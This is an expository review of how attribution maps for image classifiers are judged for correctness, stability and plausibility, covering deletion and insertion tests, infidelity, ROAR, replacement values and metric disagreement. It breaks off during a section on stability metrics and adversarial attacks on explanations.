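# Stability, correctness and plausibility of feature-importance explanations for image classifiers

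## What do stability, correctness and plausibility mean for an attribution map?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "boat". A feature-importance explanation of that decision is an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the label. Papers also call it a saliency map or a heatmap. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a classifier. People who have to act on its output, such as doctors, may see the map beside the label and take it as a reason to accept or doubt the prediction.

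Whether a map deserves that role depends mostly on three properties. A map is correct if it reflects what the classifier does, stable if it stays similar when the image or the classifier's behaviour hardly changes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects the classifier to use. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) studies the three together for image classifiers. Researchers still disagree about how to measure each of them.

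### What the classifier computes

A classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand raw scores for every image, one per class. These scores are called logits, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by applying the softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

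Attribution methods usually explain the raw score of one class, normally the winning one, rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose the scores are 4 for boat, 2 for car and 1 for dog. The softmax then gives boat a probability of 0.84. If a change to the image lowers the car score to 0, the probability of boat rises to 0.94, although the boat score has not changed. A map of the probability would therefore mix evidence for boats with evidence against cars. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and later work on attribution mostly does the same.

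Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Their layers slide small filters over the image and produce feature maps, which are grids whose cells record how strongly a pattern appears at each location. Early layers respond to edges, and deep layers respond to things like wheels or faces. Between layers, the network usually applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The final part of the network turns the deepest feature maps into class scores.

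### How the recurring methods compute a map

In a linear classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights show which pixels matter. The plain gradient method extends this idea to a nonlinear deep network by approximating it near a given image with a linear function. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues compute them in a single backward pass and keep, for each pixel, the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

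Derivatives describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight path from a reference image x′ to the real image x and accumulates the derivatives of the class score S along the way:

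score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a reference of 0, the derivative is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half. The average derivative, ½, times the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. For an image, the pixel scores likewise add up to the difference between the class score at the image and at the reference. The reference, which papers call the baseline, supplies a replacement value for every pixel and is usually black. With a black reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the image is already black, so those pixels always score zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this drawback with a black camera.

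SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, which is that gradients can vary a lot between images that look the same. It computes gradient maps for several noisy copies of the image and averages them. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a recommended noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) also combined the averaging with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, so it can be added to other methods as well as used on its own.

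Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the ordinary backward pass at every ReLU, letting a gradient through only if both the gradient and the ReLU's input are positive. The resulting maps look cleaner, but their values are no longer true derivatives of the class score.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout. For each feature map, it averages the derivative of the class score over all cells and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The attribution map is coarse because it is enlarged from a small grid, often around 7 by 7 cells.

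FEM (Feature-based Explanation Method) uses the same layer but no derivatives. In each feature map, it marks the cells whose value is at least K standard deviations above the mean, with K = 1 in the original work. It weights each of these binary maps by the mean of its feature map, adds them up and enlarges the sum. The multi-layer version, ML-FEM, repeats this at many depths. For the ResNet50 network used in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022), this produces 16 maps, which a small extra network merges into one. The developers of ML-FEM trained that extra network on gaze density maps, which record where people looked in an image. This training builds in a preference for what people look at, so a high plausibility score is less surprising for ML-FEM than for another method.

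Masking methods don't need access to the network's internals. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image, records the class score each time, and gives each pixel roughly the average score of the trials in which it was visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches are visible. The linear model's weights form the map. Both methods must replace the hidden pixels with something, so the replacement value matters here too.

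Nearly all of these methods depend on the class being explained. Explaining "dock" instead of "boat" changes the derivatives, the Grad-CAM weights and the masked scores. The exceptions are FEM and ML-FEM, which, as Xu-Darme and colleagues note, return the same map for every class. This makes FEM fast, but its map leaves out the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores.

Some of the methods need changes for vision transformers, newer classifiers that cut the image into square patches and pass information between all of them. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, RISE and LIME work unchanged, since they use only derivatives or outputs. Grad-CAM and FEM use convolutional feature maps, so the transformer's patch vectors must first be arranged back into a grid. Guided backpropagation depends on ReLUs, which most vision transformers replace with a smoother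 function, so its rule must be changed.

Each method thus depends on a choice that the classifier doesn't determine: a reference image, a path, or a type of noise or mask. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that a map has meaning only relative to them. Two methods can therefore produce different maps of the same decision without either having a bug, and anyone choosing between the maps needs a standard to judge them by.

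### Three comparisons

An attribution map is correct if it matches how the model made its prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. If a classifier labels a dog as a cat because of its ears, a map that marks the ears is correct. Every metric for correctness is a proxy, because we have no record of the model's true reasoning to compare the map with. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people cannot supply it either, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes this as an open problem for language models. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is futile to ask whether a method is simply correct or incorrect, because any explanation simplifies and somebody will always find a counterexample.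 They would rather measure correctness by degree.

Stability compares one explanation with another. The older definition requires similar maps for similar images. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) adds the condition that the model's responses to the two images should be nearly identical. Xu-Darme and colleagues go further and require similar maps for similar model behaviour. The difference matters because the older definition can be checked without considering how the classifier's behaviour changes between the two images.

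Researchers disagree somewhat about whether stability is separate from correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of correctness assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, a map is incorrect if it changes when the image and output barely change. But a network could use different reasoning on two similar images and reach nearly the same score, in which case a correct map should change. Jacovi and Goldberg described the assumption as one that researchers make and left its validity for others to discuss.

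Plausibility is how well an explanation matches human expectations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. It also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, a stronger position than most of the field takes.

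The terms for these properties vary considerably. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties of a good explanation, three of which correspond to stability, correctness and plausibility. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluation and reduced the list to seven.

| Property | The map is set against | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Other names |
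|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the model | correctness | fidelity | faithfulness, descriptive accuracy |
| Stability | another map | continuity | continuity | robustness, (low) sensitivity |
| Plausibility | a person's expectation | coherence | plausibility | persuasiveness, alignment |

Three terms are easy to misread. In most papers on stability, "sensitivity" is a defect, meaning that a map changes too easily. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the requirement that if the image and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. "Consistency" sounds like stability, but Nauta and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations, which depends mostly on whether the method involves chance. "Completeness" can mean either the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients or the share of the model's behaviour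 that an explanation covers, depending on the paper.

### A classifier that recognises boats by the water

An invented example shows that an attribution map can have some of these three properties without the others. Suppose a team trains a classifier on photographs in which boats nearly always float on water. The classifier labels new photographs of boats well, but its boat score depends on the water. Moving the boat onto a lawn makes the score drop sharply, while erasing the boat and keeping the water barely changes it.

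A map that highlights the water is correct, and most people would say it looks wrong. It may not be stable either. Perhaps the score depends on ripples in one photograph and, after a slight change in brightness, on the line of the horizon. A correct map then has to jump from one to the other. (Under Xu-Darme and colleagues' definition this would not count against it, since the model's behaviour changed too.)

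A map that marks the top left corner of every photograph is perfectly stable, but it is neither correct nor plausible. Researchers use dummy explanations like this to test whether a metric can give a good score to a bad explanation.

Finally, a method might outline the hull in one photograph and only the sail in a nearly identical copy. A person who sees either map will probably find it plausible. But the method is unstable because the maps differ, and both maps are incorrect because the classifier's score depends on neither the hull nor the sail. Each property can therefore occur without the other two.

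The boat classifier is a counterexample to the argument by Zhukov and colleagues that when a classifier gets the label right, a good explanation should agree with where people look, because neural networks are meant to imitate human decision-making. The classifier's label is right and people look at the boat, but the correct map shows the sea. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of correctness altogether, and I think the boat case supports their view, at least for classifiers that nobody has checked for shortcuts of this type. Using context is not always a fault, though. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a butterfly on a leaf where Integrated Gradients also gives weight to the leaf, which may well be fair evidence for a butterfly.

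This is a practical problem because a viewer sees only the map. If it shows water, either the classifier has learned the wrong thing or the explanation method has failed, and Dembinsky and colleagues stress that people cannot reliably tell which. If it shows the hull, the classifier may be sound, or a bad map may be hiding a flaw in the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Yet looking at examples was long a common way to evaluate a method. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of 312 papers introducing an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 offered only individual examples as evidence.

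### Rank correlation

Each metric scores explanations on one of these properties. The scores are on different scales, so we can't directly compare a correctness score with a plausibility score, but we can compare how two metrics rank the same methods. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (one is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

Say metric A ranks five methods, from best to worst, as P, Q, R, S, T, and metric B ranks them Q, P, R, T, S. Four methods have moved by one place and R has not moved. Spearman's coefficient squares these differences in rank, adds them up (here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4) and, for n methods without ties, computes

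1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Kendall's coefficient counts pairs instead. Of the ten possible pairs of methods, the metrics agree on the order of eight and disagree on two, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same two rankings score 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the coefficient, so values from studies that use different coefficients are not directly comparable. Because low numbers are good for some metrics and high numbers for others, Xu-Darme and colleagues flip signs beforehand so that agreement always gives a value near 1.

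A high rank correlation between two metrics calls for caution when they rank only a few methods. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those have a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or more with metric A's ranking. Two unrelated metrics would therefore reach 0.8 by chance about one time in fifteen.

The same coefficient can also measure how similarly two maps rank the features of one input. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

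## How is correctness measured, and why do its measures disagree?

Nobody can look up which pixels a classifier used, so most tests of correctness are experiments. The tester changes pixels according to an attribution map, runs the classifier again and compares the new class score with the old one. The tests differ in which pixels they change, what they replace them with and which response counts as success. In the formulas below, S(x) is the class score for image x, and φᵢ is the value the map gives pixel i.

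### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most popular tests along with the masking method of that name. Deletion starts from the original image. It sets the highest-scored pixels to zero, records the class probability, moves on to the next batch and continues until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map has found the pixels that the classifier depends on, the probability collapses early and the area is small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so here a large area is good. For an image with d pixels, the two scores are roughly

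deletion = (1/d) × Σₖ S(x without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/d) × Σₖ S(x with only its top k pixels)

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not rely on human judgement, so that it would not penalise a map for correctly highlighting the background, such as the water that the boat classifier used.

They insert pixels into a blurred canvas because an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, and blur makes such mistakes less likely. But blur works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two scores therefore differ in their replacement value as well as their direction.

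A close relative of deletion, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages how far the score has fallen during the first L steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [S(x) − S(x after k steps)]

Testers can remove the most relevant pixels first, in which case a large value is good, or the least relevant first, in which case a small value is good.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies compute the scores over all pixels and others over only 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability, although most attribution methods explain the raw score.

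The first few steps have the most influence on both deletion and insertion results. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that deletion therefore tests the classifier mainly on images close to the original, and insertion mainly on images close to the blurred or blank starting image. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion. Both papers prefer deletion, but the second also proposes an attribution method that leads on deletion, so its preference favors its own method.

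### Average drop, increase and gain

A second family of metrics uses the map as a dimmer. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are and pixels with a value of 0 turn black. With p as the class probability before masking and o as the probability after it:

average drop = mean of max(0, p − o)/p

average increase = share of images for which o > p

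average gain = mean of max(0, o − p)/(1 − p)

If masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the drop is zero, the image counts towards the average increase, and the gain is 50%. A good map has a low average drop and a high increase and gain, because hiding irrelevant pixels should not lower the probability and may raise it by removing distractions.

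A dummy explanation can score well on average drop. If it gives every pixel a 1, except for a single 0 in the corner, the masked image is almost unchanged and the drop is about zero. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) also uses a reversed version, which hides the important pixels and counts a large drop as good. The same dummy scores well on that version too, because the reversed mask blacks out nearly everything. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they use only the order of the pixels.

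### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Neither family so far checks whether the map's numbers are the right size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the map as a forecast. They subtract a random perturbation I from the image, use the map to predict how much the score will fall, and take the average squared error:

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

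Low infidelity is good. (Two metrics by Xu-Darme and colleagues, CLE and LRC, also judge a map by its predictions, using a local surrogate.)

Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed it in 2020, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, restate the definition. The tester draws many random sets T of n pixels, replaces the pixels in each set and computes

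correlation between S(x) − S(x without T) and Σ φᵢ over the pixels in T

Doubling every value in a map leaves this correlation unchanged, while it can ruin the map's infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues also showed that the map with the lowest possible infidelity depends on the perturbation. When pixels are changed very slightly, one at a time, the best map is the plain gradient. When one pixel is removed completely, the best map is occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much S falls when that pixel alone is removed. When the whole image is replaced by a reference image in one step, any map whose values add up to the difference in score is optimal, including Integrated Gradients. When random sets of pixels are perturbed with a particular weighting, the best map consists of Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be added.

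Yeh and colleagues present this as a way to unify the methods. It also means that the choice of perturbation largely determines which method can score best. For photographs, they suggest removing whole squares, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information when the neighbouring pixels remain.

### The parameter-randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that keeps the image fixed, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) credits this test, and a companion test that trains the network on random labels, with identifying methods whose maps depended only on the input image. An edge detector fails the test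 for this reason, although its maps can look much like those of real attribution methods.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that found the pixels a network relies on most and then highlighted all the others would pass, because its maps would change with the weights, but every map would be wrong. The test can rule out a method, but it can't show that a map is correct or rank the methods that pass.

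Even a failed randomisation test needs interpretation. FEM ignores the network's final layers, so randomising only those layers would leave its map unchanged, however well the map describes the features.

### A score with three features

A small example shows that these metrics can disagree when nothing is uncertain. Let the score be

S = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2 × x₃

with all three features equal to 1, so that S = 1.2, and let removal set a feature to 0. The first two features are substitutes, like two headlights when one is enough to recognise a car.

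Removing x₁ leaves the score unchanged, because x₂ still supplies the maximum. Removing x₃ lowers the score by 0.2. A removal test therefore ranks x₃ above x₁. But a retention test ranks x₁ above x₃, because x₁ alone gives a score of 1.0 and x₃ alone gives 0.2.

The full curves disagree even more sharply. Since x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, a map can put the features in only three distinct orders. The areas under the curves, on a scale where the full width is 1, are:

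| Order in the map | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The best order for insertion is the worst one for deletion. A map does better on insertion if it lists one of the substitutes and then moves on to something new, but better on deletion if it lists both together, because the classifier's score collapses only when both are gone.

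Faithfulness correlation can rank the same two maps of the same model in opposite orders, depending on the set size n, the number of features removed at a time. Suppose the occlusion map has values (0, 0, 0.2) and the Shapley map has values (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). If the tester removes one feature at a time, the model's score falls by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the occlusion map has a correlation of +1 and the Shapley map −1. If the tester removes two at a time, the score falls by 1.0 when x₁ and x₂ are removed and by 0.2 for each of the other two pairs, so the Shapley map has a correlation of +1 and the occlusion map −1.

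### Images unlike the training data

Real networks add a problem that the example avoids, because a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing information or the image's strange appearance.

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 with RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as computing a map for every training image, replacing the most relevant pixels, and training a new network of the same design on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on such images, unfamiliar inputs no longer explain a drop in accuracy. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels probably held information that mattered.

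ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new network for each attribution method at each level of removal. Ten methods at five levels would take fifty training runs. It also can't score individual maps, only methods as a whole, which is why Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

A more basic objection, from Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) in *EvalAttAI*, is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a network uses only the left headlight, and a correct map marks it. Once the left headlight is removed from the training images, a new network can learn to use the right one without losing accuracy. ROAR would then give the correct map a bad score.

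Nielsen and colleagues avoid removal. Their test adds a faint copy of the map to the image in several steps and measures how fast accuracy falls. The plain gradient performed best, as expected, because for small steps of a given length it is the direction in which a score changes fastest. As with infidelity, the choice of perturbation favours a particular method.

Gomez and Mouchère tried a form of retraining that takes less computation. They included masked images in the network's original training and then explained that same network, so the map and the test concern one model. However, the conclusions apply to a network trained this way, and most classifiers in use are not.

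### The choice of replacement value

Picard and colleagues tested how much the replacement value affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50 network, and varied only the values that replaced the removed pixels. The eleven replacements included noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled patches and versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a developer could make a preferred method look good by choosing a suitable one.

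Insertion rankings were much steadier on the same network, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. They used the network's internal features to measure each altered image's distance from the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion may be stable because it mostly rewards maps that quickly make the altered images resemble the training data. With a vision transformer, insertion rankings became slightly unstable too.

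The replacement value matters even in a linear model, where the score S is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order for deletion starts with the largest wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all produce that order. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the score changes on average by wᵢ/2 whatever the pixel's value, so the best order depends only on the weights.

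Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal in the second case. Their proof has a sign error, since adding positive noise to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the score, while a better deletion result requires a lower one. The optimal order starts with the smallest weights, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. Different maps of the same simple model are still optimal for the two replacement values, so the main point holds.

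Some metrics can miss a method's error because they replace pixels with the same value that the method uses as its reference. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference can overlook a black camera. Deletion can't detect this error if it replaces pixels with black, because painting the camera black doesn't change the image.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information without producing a strange image, and none of the existing values did both well. Most weren't even neutral, because the networks still confidently predicted some class when given an image made up entirely of the replacement value. Filling the removed region with a realistic, computer-generated background doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a generator will replace the snow with more snow and may also cover the dog with it.

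Their remedy is to build a replacement image for each network. An optimiser starts from the typical frequency content of the training images and adjusts the image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting image gives that network almost no evidence for any class. It was a better compromise between removing information and looking normal than the standard replacements were.

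This is a reasonable improvement, but it doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of methods is right. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may miss the best image. Different networks also get different replacements, which makes their deletion scores harder to compare. Blücher and colleagues had earlier proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues found that this difference also depends on the replacement value, although it had looked stable when fewer replacements were tried.

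### Do the metrics give consistent readings?

Tomsett and colleagues had already raised doubts about these metrics in 2019, using statistics from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater of the attribution methods and measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance.

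They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network. The metrics were AOPC in both orders of removal and a correlation-based metric that changes one pixel at a time. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

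The highest α was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first and replaced with the average colour. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The edge detector helped raise even this figure, because the metric consistently ranked it low. Without the edge detector, α was 0.37, and using random colours instead of the average reduced it further to 0.13. For the single-pixel metric, α never exceeded 0.18.

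The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from pairs of metrics across the images. The correlations between the single-pixel metric and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first were between 0.00 and 0.34. Even when two versions of that AOPC metric differed only in the replacement value, their correlations were only 0.57 to 0.77. Reversing the order of removal reversed the ranking of methods, and the edge detector did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Edge detectors give low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

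These results come from a single small network, and Tomsett and colleagues offered them only as proof that such metrics can be unreliable. A low α also does not necessarily mean that a metric is unreliable, because one attribution method may be more correct on frogs and another on ships. A perfect metric would then rank the methods differently from image to image.

Gomez and Mouchère tested the idea that part of the inconsistency comes from networks behaving erratically on masked images. They trained ResNet50 networks on five datasets with various combinations of masked images, adversarially perturbed images and a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Then they ranked 12 attribution methods with eight metrics. All three changes together raised α by 0.08 on average. Masked images alone raised it by 0.06, and adversarial images alone lowered it slightly.

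The averages combine very different results. With masked images and the modified loss, α on a dataset of cars rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the reversed version of average drop, but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for average drop. Erratic behaviour on masked images therefore seems to cause some of the inconsistency, but far from all of it.

### One quantity or several questions?

The metrics may disagree because each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, correctness. If so, better replacement values and more robust networks should bring their results closer together. Or the metrics may measure different properties, and would then disagree even if each were perfect.

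Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second view. They see faithfulness, their word for correctness, as an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should represent the model's behaviour accurately, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a map doesn't specify one. Different tests are needed depending on whether the map is taken to mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, that those pixels are enough to support the prediction, or that each value predicts what a change to its pixel would do.

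They break a metric down into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets against the original. The assessment is the rule for which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation is the way the results combine into one number. Four of the metrics above look like this:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | top-ranked pixels replaced, in growing numbers | the score should be low | mean |
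| Insertion | top-ranked pixels restored, in growing numbers | the score should be high | mean |
| Infidelity | random perturbations | the map should predict the change in score | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n pixels replaced | larger sums in the map should go with larger falls in score | correlation |

The framework covers metrics that compare a fixed model's responses to different inputs. It does not cover ROAR or the randomisation test, because both change the model.

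To show that measurement error isn't the only cause of the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features and a known score for every combination they need. They then evaluate three maps with three metrics: infidelity, the fall in score when the map's top two features are removed, and the fall when only those two remain. A different map scores best on each metric. The three-feature example above leads to the same conclusion with a simpler formula. Neither example has any noise, or any training data for an altered input to differ from, so the thermometer view can't explain the disagreement.

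Another of their arguments is less convincing. They say that because their framework reproduces each metric exactly, the metrics must differ in what they define and not in how well they measure it. But two thermometers can use different formulas, one for the length of a mercury column and one for the resistance of a wire, and still measure the same temperature. Writing out the metrics' formulas precisely therefore doesn't settle whether they measure a common quantity. The constructed examples and the observation that a map can be read in several ways support their conclusion better.

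The thermometer view still explains part of the evidence. If a metric gives different scores when pixels are replaced with grey and when they are replaced with random colours, and the tester only wanted to remove the pixels, the difference looks like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the replacement value is sometimes an imperfect way of removing a feature and sometimes part of the question, because "why this score rather than the score for a black image?" is a different question from "why this score rather than the score for a typical image?"

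Another response is to settle on one definition. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, do this for classifiers with smooth scores and continuous inputs. They require a positive value to mean that slightly increasing the feature raises the score, and the size of the values to be proportional to the changes. They prove that a method meeting these requirements either amounts to the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the classifier. This result concerns small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the boat were missing from the photograph, which is a large change. In the three-feature example, the gradient doesn't exist at (1, 1, 1), because raising x₁ raises the score but lowering x₁ doesn't change it.

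If the metrics do answer different questions, the choice between them should depend on the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which American lenders must give rejected credit applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the reasons named. This counts against ranking the reasons by Shapley values if the notice is meant to help applicants improve their position or spot errors in their records.

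A developer needs a removal test to find out whether an image classifier could work without the water in the background, and a retention test to find out whether water alone is enough to produce the label "boat".

If the disagreement between metrics is mostly noise, deletion and insertion should converge as networks get better at handling masked images. If the metrics measure different things, they should continue to disagree wherever the evidence in an image is redundant, as with the two headlights, and agree mainly where each feature adds a separate amount to the score. Picard and colleagues' linear model fits the second prediction, because deletion and insertion give the same maps the best scores for a given replacement value. Gomez and Mouchère measured agreement between images and left agreement between metrics for later work, so their experiments can't show which prediction holds for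 real networks.

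## How is stability measured when the model itself may be unstable?

To measure stability, a tester changes an image slightly, recomputes the attribution map and measures how much the map has changed. A large change can come from an erratic explanation method or from a classifier that processes the two images differently. The oldest metrics don't distinguish between these causes, but several newer ones are designed to.

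### LIP and max-sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, took a measure of smoothness from calculus, the local Lipschitz constant, or LIP for short. Let φ(x) be the whole map for image x, and let ‖a‖ be the length of a list of numbers a, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

LIP(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all images x′ within a distance ε of x

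If LIP is 5, the map changes at most five times as much as the image does. Low values are good, but no particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use LIP only to compare methods. They restrict it to a small neighbourhood because nobody expects very different images to have similar explanations.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with infidelity, leaves out the division:

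max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all images x′ within a distance r of x

For the same neighbourhood, it can never exceed LIP times r. Yeh and colleagues prefer it mainly because random sampling estimates it reliably.

A constant map gets a perfect 0 on both metrics, and Yeh and colleagues accept that such a map is vacuous. Both metrics also depend on the map's scale, so dividing every value by ten makes a map look ten times more stable, although a viewer would see the same picture. Researchers still use these metrics. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) ranks a new version of Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity, LIP and one of the relative metrics described below.

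### Random noise and adversarial search

Testers can't check every image in a neighbourhood, so they have to sample. Adding random noise is the simplest method, but it can miss the worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. An adversarial search looks for the worst case deliberately.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested both random noise and changes found by search. On handwritten digits, random noise barely changed the classifier's confidence but dramatically changed some maps, especially those from LIME. To estimate LIP, they used an optimiser that chooses each new image based on the results so far, limited to 200 tries per image. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, it found a nearly indistinguishable copy with a very different gradient map, though the label's probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs, so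 the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had already made the same point with stronger attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, conference version 2019). They altered images in ways people cannot see, keeping the predicted label the same but completely changing the map. The attacks worked on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT, for both ImageNet photographs and the small CIFAR-10 images. According to an intuitive explanation in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), an ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, whereas this kind moves it along the boundary, so the label stays the same.

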